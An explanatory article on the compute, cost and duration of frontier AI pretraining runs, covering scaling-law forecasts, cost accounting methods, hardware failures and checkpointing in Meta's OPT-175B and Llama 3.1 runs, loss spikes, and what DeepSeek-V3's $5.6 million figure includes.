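# Frontier AI pretraining runs: cost, scale and delay, and the naming of model generations

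## What a pretraining run is and how its compute and cost are counted

Pretraining is the longest stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also uses the most compute, meaning the amount of calculation. A developer gathers a very large body of text and other data, then uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model until it predicts that data well. The largest of these runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers seldom publish what they spent, how long a run took or whether the result met their hopes. The public mostly sees a name, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and a new name does not always mean a new run.

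### Tokens, base models and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The model is a long list of numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia.

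Pretraining produces a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a user's question with more questions. Post-training covers all the training that follows. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. A developer can build several released versions on one base model, so a new version name doesn't necessarily mean a new pretraining run.

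Developers follow a run by its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability that the model gave to each true next token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them. Here is the sum with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
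|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average is 3.07. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 instead, its loss would be 2.84. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of zero. Small differences in loss can matter a lot because the average is taken over millions of tokens. A fall of 0.1 means that the model typically gave each true token about 10% more probability.

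Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Computer code is more predictable than a novel, so any model will have a lower loss on the code. The text should also be "held out", meaning the model never trained on it. Otherwise, the loss may be low only because the model has memorised the passage.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

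A frontier run (one at the leading edge of the field) costs too much to try twice, so developers forecast its loss beforehand. They can do this because loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grow. For the discovery of these curves, the scaling laws, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). In its simplest form the law is

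L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss and C the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that the developer finds by fitting the curve to small trial runs. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three trial runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP end at losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is four-fifths as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by four-fifths as much as the one before, the next four will lower it by 0.128, 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066, and a run of 10^26 FLOP should end at about 1.86. The three trials together use about one nine-thousandth of the compute of that run.

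Small errors in the trial runs can change this forecast considerably. If the third trial had ended at 2.25 instead of 2.24, the same arithmetic would give 1.94 for the large run. That difference of 0.01 in one small run moves the forecast by 0.08, which is more than the last tenfold increase in compute should improve the result. Developers therefore fit their curves to many more than three runs. They also usually treat the number of parameters and the number of tokens as separate terms, so that they can work out how large a model to build for a given budget. Even then, the curve holds only for the training recipe used in the small runs. A change in the data, the design of the model or the arithmetic on the chips can make the large run's result differ from the forecast.

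Some of the small runs test the training method, because a failed small run costs much less than a failed large one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called such experiments essential before a long and costly pretraining run, as quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

### From model size to chip-hours

A short rule gives the compute of a pretraining run:

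C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so their N is much smaller than their full size.

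A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. The rule is approximate because it ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but the error is small compared with the other uncertainties in this subject.

The largest of those is that outsiders rarely know N or D any more. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute where Cottier is a senior researcher, keeps a public database of AI models and has to estimate many of its entries. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch's method. Epoch prefers to count operations, but when it can't, it estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Failing that, it infers compute from a reported cost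 or from how the model scores beside others of known size. Epoch counts all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, and includes fine-tuning in the total, so its figures are not strictly for pretraining.

The hardware route also requires utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips run below peak speed when they wait for data or for each other. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4×10^14. The calculation below applies this rate to the run of 10^26 FLOP.

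- 10^26 FLOP divided by 4×10^14 FLOP per second is 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- On 50,000 chips, that takes 1,389 hours, or 58 days.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million.

The price is realistic, since Epoch AI takes about $2 per H100-hour as the general industry rate. The utilisation figure is less certain. At 30% instead of 40%, the same run needs 93 million chip-hours, lasts 77 days and costs $185 million, but produces the same model.

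The 58-day figure also assumes that nothing breaks. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). A run longer than roughly nine months doesn't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would finish with a better model.

### Three ways of stating the cost

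The $139 million is a rental-price cost, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by the market rental price per chip-hour. It is the easiest figure to work out, and the rent already covers electricity and networking. But large developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so the public price tends to overstate what they pay.

Amortised cost starts from the purchase price and asks how much of it the run used up. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips get better for the money, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth about 72% of its original price after one year. Their formula for the run is

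amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. They then add the cost of energy. Suppose that the developer of the invented run paid $40,000 for each chip, including its share of servers and networking, and started training at once. The 69 million chip-hours are about 7,900 chip-years, and the hardware loses about $102 million of its value. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds roughly $9 million, for a total of $111 million. If the chips were already a year old, the hardware part would fall to $74 million.

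However, $111 million is not enough to start such a run. Fifty thousand chips at that price cost $2 billion, and amortised cost spreads that sum over all the work the chips will do. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase price of $800 million. Amortised cost is the right figure for judging whether the model paid for itself, while the purchase price is the right one for judging who could afford to build it.

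Both methods cover only the cost of the final training run, which produces the released base model. Development cost covers the whole project, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. To account for the extra computing, Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's compute by a factor they estimate at between 1.2 and 4. They then add staff pay, including company shares.

| Measure | Invented run | What it covers | What it leaves out |
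|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | About $111 million | Lost value of the hardware during the final run, plus energy | Experiments, staff, data, the building, most of the purchase price |
| Rental-price cost | About $139 million | Market rent for the chip-hours of the final run | Experiments, staff, data, any discount the developer gets |
| Development cost | $133 million to $444 million, before staff | The whole project | In Epoch's version, the purchase of data, the building and operations staff |

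Counting experiments as well as the final run can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. Experiments are a large expense, since final runs of released models accounted for only a minority of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024.

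### What Epoch AI found in 2024

Most public statements about the cost of training go back to the study by Cottier and colleagues. Their June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, gives cost estimates for 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. Amortised cost had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A later version of the paper uses 41 models and finds the same rate. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, which is good evidence for the trend but a reason to be cautious about any single figure. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

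The growth rate depends somewhat on whether the study includes models trained on Google's own chips. Google does not sell these chips, so the study had to estimate their cost. Without those models, the rate rises to about 3 times a year.

The study worked out development costs for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's replication of GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total and energy for 2% to 6%. Hardware made up nearly all the rest. For GPT-4, hardware cost $90 million over all of development, more than twice the $40 million cost of hardware and energy for the final run.

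The staff shares are less reliable than the rest. Cottier and colleagues counted the people named on each technical report, then guessed how much of their time went to the project. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they allowed a range of 5% to 80% per person. They regard the 49% staff share for Gemini Ultra as unusually high, partly because its report names 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Salaries do seem to be a major cost, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether they make up a third or a half of the total. They also cover only four models, the latest from 2023, so they are weak evidence about projects in 2026.

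### The largest and most expensive runs in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate in Epoch's database, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, as Our World in Data reported on 2 December. That is a little over nine times the compute of the invented run. Epoch's method is not precise enough to justify two significant figures. It grades estimates as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in either direction. Even at the "confident" grade, the interval for GPT-6 Astra would run from about 3×10^26 to 3×10^27 FLOP.

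The number of GPUs used allows a rough check of the compute estimate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If each of those newer chips did 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 109 days to perform the estimated total. That is a plausible length for a frontier run, so the estimate is at least roughly right.

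The training run with the highest compute figure in the database may not be the largest, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The top seven all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is absent, probably because of missing data rather than small training runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

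Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Costs rise more slowly because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year, without an interval, and the growth in computing per dollar at a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The three figures are roughly consistent, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

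Growth rates of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year fit less well with the record of the most expensive runs. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts that record using Epoch's amortised estimates, in 2023 prices. It shows a roughly tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Over those three years and four months, the cost roughly doubled each year. At 2.4 times a year it would have risen about 18-fold, and at 3.5 times about 65-fold. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, since GPT-4 was exceptionally expensive for its time, and part must come from models with no cost estimate. The chart therefore doesn't prove a slowdown, but 3.5 times a year should not be treated as a measured rate for the most expensive runs.

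The best-documented figure of this size is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, whether calculated from rental prices or from depreciation and power. The two methods therefore don't always differ by a factor of two, as they did in the 2024 study. Their agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate, however, because both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch derived from public statements by xAI that it describes as often vague.

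GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4×10^26 FLOP would cost $1.3 billion at the speed and rental price of the hypothetical run. Epoch finds that the computing a dollar buys roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the kind OpenAI used, took over the market. If rental prices for computing fell accordingly, the final run cost roughly $650 million, though the compute estimate behind that figure is itself uncertain.

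### When a run falls short

People who call a training run disappointing can mean quite different things, and news reports often do not make clear which.

The most technical meaning is a loss higher than forecast. The invented scaling law predicted a loss of 1.86 for the run of 10^26 FLOP. If the run had ended at 1.93, the model would still have been better than any of the trial models. But the same curve predicts 1.93 for a run with a tenth of the compute, so the other nine-tenths would have brought no improvement. Normally only the developer can detect such a shortfall, because outsiders know neither the forecast nor the loss.

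Benchmark scores can also be lower than the developer hoped. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and its scores are only loosely related to loss. Loss is an average over every token, including many easy ones, whereas solving a mathematics problem may depend on a single step. Raschka points out that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how closely it still tracks perceived performance. Post-training also affects scores. A good base model can score badly because its post-training went wrong, and a developer can raise an old base model's scores without new pretraining.

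A run can also improve a model by too little to justify the cost. Scaling laws make this likely even when everything works. In the invented series, the first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the last by only 0.066, though each step cost ten times as much as the one before. A run can meet its forecast exactly and still produce a model that customers will not pay extra for, especially if a rival sells a similar one for less. For example, Transformer reported that Grok 4 had trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

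Measuring benchmark gains over several years requires a common scale, because models eventually reach the top of any single test. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), giving more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

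The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that use reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Developers can tune a model to do well on the well-known benchmarks used in the index, which raises its score above its real ability. Better pretraining and better post-training both raise ECI, so a higher score does not show which of them improved.

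## OPT-175B and Llama 3.1 405B: interruptions and lost time during a run

The invented run of 10^26 FLOP would take 58 days on 50,000 chips if nothing broke, but on a cluster of that size something probably breaks about once an hour. The best public records of how failures affect a schedule come from Meta's runs for OPT-175B, which it trained at the end of 2021, and Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of smaller models that also lost time to hardware failures, says that complete logbooks are rare and cites OPT's as an example.

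One fault can stop a whole run because the GPUs, the chips most developers use for training, work in step. Each group of GPUs processes its share of a batch of text, then the groups combine their results, adjust the parameters and start the next batch together. If one GPU fails, thousands of others sit idle. The run has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the rest of the training state, and repeat the work done since.

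### OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B so that outside researchers could study a model of GPT-3's size. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the company was also releasing its day-to-day training logbook, which runs to 114 pages.

The OPT-175B run used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in all. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used only 124 servers at a time. Because engineers replaced many more servers than they made manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues infer that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

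The OPT-175B run needed about 4.3×10^23 FLOP. At 147 trillion operations a second per GPU, 992 GPUs could do that in 34 days, but training spanned 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that 52% to 59% of the time was spent training, depending partly on whether the run lasted 63 days or the 56 that Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given elsewhere. These figures are probably too low, because 147 trillion was the highest speed the team reached. If the average was a tenth lower, the run spent about 60% of the 63 days training, which still leaves 25 days unaccounted for.

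### Llama 3.1 405B

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 88 times as much as OPT-175B, on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the run, during which training stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data, and 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
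| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64.0% |
| Software | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.7% |

Meta's paper attributes 58.7% of interruptions to GPUs, but its own counts add up to 64%. The error is in the largest category, faulty GPUs, which caused 148 of the 419 interruptions. That is 35.3%, but the paper prints 30.1%. The servers' roughly 4,096 CPUs caused only two interruptions.

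The 54 days cover only part of the run. At the reported speed of 400 trillion operations a second per GPU, 16,384 GPUs would need 67 days to complete pretraining even with no interruptions.

Despite these failures, the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At most 130 of the 1,296 hours were lost, an average of under 17 minutes per stop. Only three stops needed significant manual work, whereas OPT-175B had needed at least 35 manual restarts with a sixteenth as many chips. Automation probably explains much of the difference. *HLAT* (2024), a report on a model trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, gives a fairly direct comparison. An experimental run without automatic recovery was up 77.83% of the time, while the main run, which had automatic recovery, was up 98.81% of the time.

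A run can also lose time without stopping. One slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, and Meta's engineers had to write tools to find these stragglers. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

### What the failure rate means for larger clusters

The 419 unexpected stops in 54 days average one every 3.1 hours. (*TrainMover* (2024), a paper on surviving interruptions, gives 2.7 hours, evidently because it includes the planned stops.) With 16,384 chips, that is one stop for every 51,000 chip-hours, so a single GPU would run for nearly six years on average before it or something connected to it stopped the job. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate, a run would stop about every half hour. OpenAI has already used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra.

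The half hour is only a rough guide, because failure rates vary widely between clusters. OPT-175B had one hardware restart about every 14,000 chip-hours, if the estimate of 70 automatic restarts is right. *TrainMover* cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,100 chip-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every five minutes. Llama's cluster was therefore reliable for its time. New clusters may fail more often at first. Salamandra's developers trained on one that had not yet entered production, and they thought this made faulty GPUs more likely.

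### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving often costs time, and saving seldom means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose that a save takes s minutes, the run saves every t minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. Saving then takes up a share s/t of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it wipes out t/2 minutes of work, a share t/(2M). The total is

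share of time lost = s/t + t/(2M)

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. That happens at

t = √(2sM)

and the share lost is then √(2s/M). *FailBench* (2026), a study of how well training systems tolerate faults, cites two papers for the rule, one by Young and a refinement by Daly from 2006. Both are older than large language models, since long scientific computations have the same problem.

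For a save that takes one minute and halts training while it lasts, the results are as follows.

| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between unexpected stops | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best spacing of one-minute saves | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 10% | 26% |
| The same with one-second saves | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Further loss if each restart takes ten minutes | 5% | 33% |

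The number of chips grows sixfold and the time lost to saving and repeated work grows by a factor of about 2.5, the square root of six. Restarts are worse, because their cost grows in direct proportion to the number of failures. A 100,000-chip run with one-minute saves and ten-minute restarts would lose more than half its time. (The formulas are approximate and get less accurate when failures are this frequent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a few points either way.)

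*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that restarts on about 10,000 GPUs often took longer than the ten minutes assumed here. The system must find replacement machines, set up their software, load the checkpoint and redo the lost work.

The time a save takes depends on the checkpoint's size and the storage's speed. Applied Compute puts a full training checkpoint for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at around 28 terabytes. The storage system that Meta used for Llama 3.1 could sustain two terabytes a second, so it could write a checkpoint of that size in about 14 seconds. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause for a save and restart together, the data centre's power demand also jumps by tens of megawatts, which Meta's researchers describe as a strain on the grid.

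### Loss spikes and rollbacks

Training can go wrong even when all the machines work. The loss normally falls slowly throughout a run. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a loss spike as a sudden rise in the loss that does not recover within a certain period. Engineers then roll the run back to a checkpoint from before the spike. They usually also change something, since an identical restart may well end in the same spike.

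When the loss diverged, the OPT team (Zhang and colleagues) lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The run then recovered. Choosing the checkpoint was difficult because a run may already be unstable before its loss diverges. They noticed that when the loss diverged, the values computed in the model's last layer also grew sharply, and a scaling factor that keeps small numbers from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic fell to zero. They chose restart points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's values would shrink.

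The OPT-175B team tried several other improvised fixes. They put a tighter limit on the size of each update, which helped early in training. They switched to a simpler update method, but progress stalled and they changed back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run after some divergences but not others. A schedule calculated from chip-hours doesn't include time for these unplanned changes.

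The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a more routine method for its Falcon models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the team resumed from the last checkpoint before the spike and skipped the next billion tokens. This gets the run past the batches that set off the spike, even if no one knows what was wrong with them.

Software can now do the rollback too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of a family of open models, describes a monitor that watches the training loss and restarts the run when the loss looks abnormal. The run saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and the monitor goes back to the last one at or before the first suspicious step. On average, that means repeating about 125 steps, plus any completed between the first suspicious step and the alarm. Nothing stops the monitor from restarting repeatedly from the same checkpoint,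 so an engineer still has to watch it.

Large runs can finish with few or no loss spikes. Meta's researchers saw few while training Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene to correct a divergence. Moonshot removed one known cause of spikes and had none in 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for its 2025 model, according to *Kimi K2* (2025).

That cause lies in attention, the part of a language model that scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an update method that lets a model learn more from each token than the usual method does. In a trial run of a smaller model, however, Muon quickly drove the largest attention scores above 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention unit after every update. If the score is over 100, QK-Clip shrinks the two sets of parameters that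 produce it. For a score of 400, it multiplies each set by one half, which brings the score down to 100. In the full run, the largest scores stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell below it without further clipping.

Kimi K2 is good evidence that this cause of spikes is avoidable, though the run was not large by frontier standards. It used 32 billion parameters per token and took about 3×10^24 FLOP, a thirteenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token and has similar limits. It caps the numbers that pass through its expert layers, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's newsletter summary of Moonshot's report. Moonshot also trained the model's image-reading component from scratch, because the ready-made version it tried first caused frequent spikes in the size of the updates.

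### Silent hardware errors

Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, is a worse fault than a GPU crash because it is harder to notice. The chips combine their results at every step, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. By the time the problem appears in the loss, there is no sign of which machine caused it.

Meta's researchers attribute only six of the 419 unexpected stops to silent corruption. The true number may be higher, since some cases go unnoticed because small errors don't visibly affect training. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of such faults. In one case, the engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to identify the bad GPUs.

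Wan and colleagues describe a quicker search for such machines. With 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23, the system divides them into six groups of four neighbours and reruns a small version of the training job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, the system regroups all the machines so that each new group takes every sixth one, and reruns the job. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, machine 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both failed groups. ByteDance needed this search for just 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs, but those failures take the longest to find. Even with the new system, dealing with a loss that had turned into an invalid number took 71 minutes on average, compared with a minute and a half for the most common GPU error.

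Hardware faults can be hard to tell from programming mistakes. In one month of ByteDance's large jobs, 62 incidents showed the same symptom, a program accessing memory it should not. The engineers traced 41 to their own code and 21 to the infrastructure. OpenAI's engineers also had to work out the causes of such faults while training GPT-4.5.

### Faster recovery

ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, is designed to handle failures as routine events and limit the time lost to each one. It saves a checkpoint at every training step. Each machine copies its part of the model to its own memory and sends a second copy to another machine while the training calculations continue, so the GPUs do not wait for slow remote storage. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a widely used method that makes the GPUs wait. Saving at every step slowed training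 by less than 0.9%, and a failure loses hardly any finished work. The spacing rule matters much less when saves take so little time.

The system also keeps spare machines switched on and tested. ByteDance calculates that four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases, because machines rarely fail at the same time. Smaller projects need proportionally more. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open model trained on 480 GPUs, with 60 servers in use and four spare, and reports hardware trouble almost every week.

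When the cause of a fault is unclear, ByteRobust removes a whole group of suspect machines. This may discard six or seven healthy machines along with one or two bad ones, but it avoids leaving 9,600 GPUs idle during an investigation. Removing the right machine also prevents repeat failures. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.3 once a monitoring service could identify the component responsible for each failure and exclude it from the next restart. By the square-root rule, that alone would cut the time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work by almost half.

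With these methods, a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. That share fell later in the run when engineers added new code for training on long texts. If it had stayed at 97% throughout, the run would have lost under three days. ByteDance's cluster was also smaller than Llama's. Wan and colleagues tested fast saves and restarts on 16,384 GPUs, but they give no productive-time figure for a full pretraining run of that size or for one on 100,000.

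A second ByteDance run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model, had faults nearly twice as often as the first. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the amount of custom code such models need. Most of the recent frontier models whose designs are public are of this type, so better hardware alone will not remove the problem.

Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Restarts to change code or data made up 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform, and they were part of the reason a job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days. These stops can shorten a run. Better code raised utilisation by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 over the course of the two large jobs. Changing the code during a run caused some failures, but the jobs would have finished later without the changes.

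### Why developers do not simply train for longer

A developer could make up for lost time by extending the run, and a longer run would also produce a better model with the same number of chips. But Epoch AI puts the limit on a run's length at about nine months.

A simple model shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that a developer wants the best model possible on a fixed date and can choose when to start. A run of length L benefits from L years of computing, but uses chips and methods that are L years old at the end. If progress multiplies the value of a year's computing by e^g every year, the result is proportional to

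L × e^(−gL)

This is largest at L = 1/g. A best length of nine months means g is 1.33, so chips and methods together improve by a factor of 3.8 a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for methods. That rate is plausible, since Moonshot reports in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

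In this model, developers gain little by training right up to the limit. A run half as long as the best one achieves 82% as much and frees the chips for other work for the remaining four and a half months. A run twice as long achieves 74% as much. The model is too strict in one respect, because developers can adopt some new methods partway through a run, as ByteDance did with its faster code, though they can't easily change the design of the AI model they are training.

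Epoch AI has estimated that frontier runs will stop getting longer around 2027, which may be too early. If GPT-6 Astra took about 109 days and runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would not reach nine months until 2029.

At the same rate of progress, 3.8 times a year, a rival who starts a month later gets about 12% more from the same budget. By this measure, the roughly five days that Meta lost in 54 days of Llama 3.1 training would correspond to about 2%, and the 29 days between the ideal and actual length of OPT-175B's run to about 11%.

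## DeepSeek: what a $5.6 million training cost includes, and the reported delay of its successor

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after pretraining it without any rollbacks. DeepSeek also published the chip-hours for each stage, so anyone can check the calculation behind the best-known cost figure in the field, $5.576 million. The calculation is correct, but the figure covers one training run, and many readers took it for the cost of developing the model.

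### How DeepSeek calculated the figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
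| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million cost is calculated at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so the $2 is an assumption about what the hours were worth rather than a price it was charged.

The hours fit the size of the model. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule C = 6ND gives

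6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that comes to 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or about 35% of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision. This speed is believable because Meta reached 400 trillion with Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which the H800 handles faster. At that rate, 2,048 chips need 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's "less than two months".

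*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates, using scaling formulas, that training a model like V3 takes 2.9×10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within about a tenth of DeepSeek's own count of hours. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million, just over half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, because it values a GPU-hour at about $1.16.

The mixture-of-experts design accounts for much of the low cost. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, it would have needed 18 times the compute and cost nearly $100 million at the same speed and price. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and it took nearly 12 times as much compute as V3.

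Companies with large budgets also do final training runs at around this price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5 billion parameters per token. That would cost $4.2 million by DeepSeek's method.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek said that its figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes.) The figure also leaves out staff and data acquisition, and it doesn't show the cost of buying the chips. At $40,000 each, the price assumed for the invented run, 2,048 chips would cost $82 million.

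The $10,000 for post-training is especially easy to misread because the table doesn't list the cost of training another model used in that stage. DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to pass on reasoning skills from a model in its R1 series.

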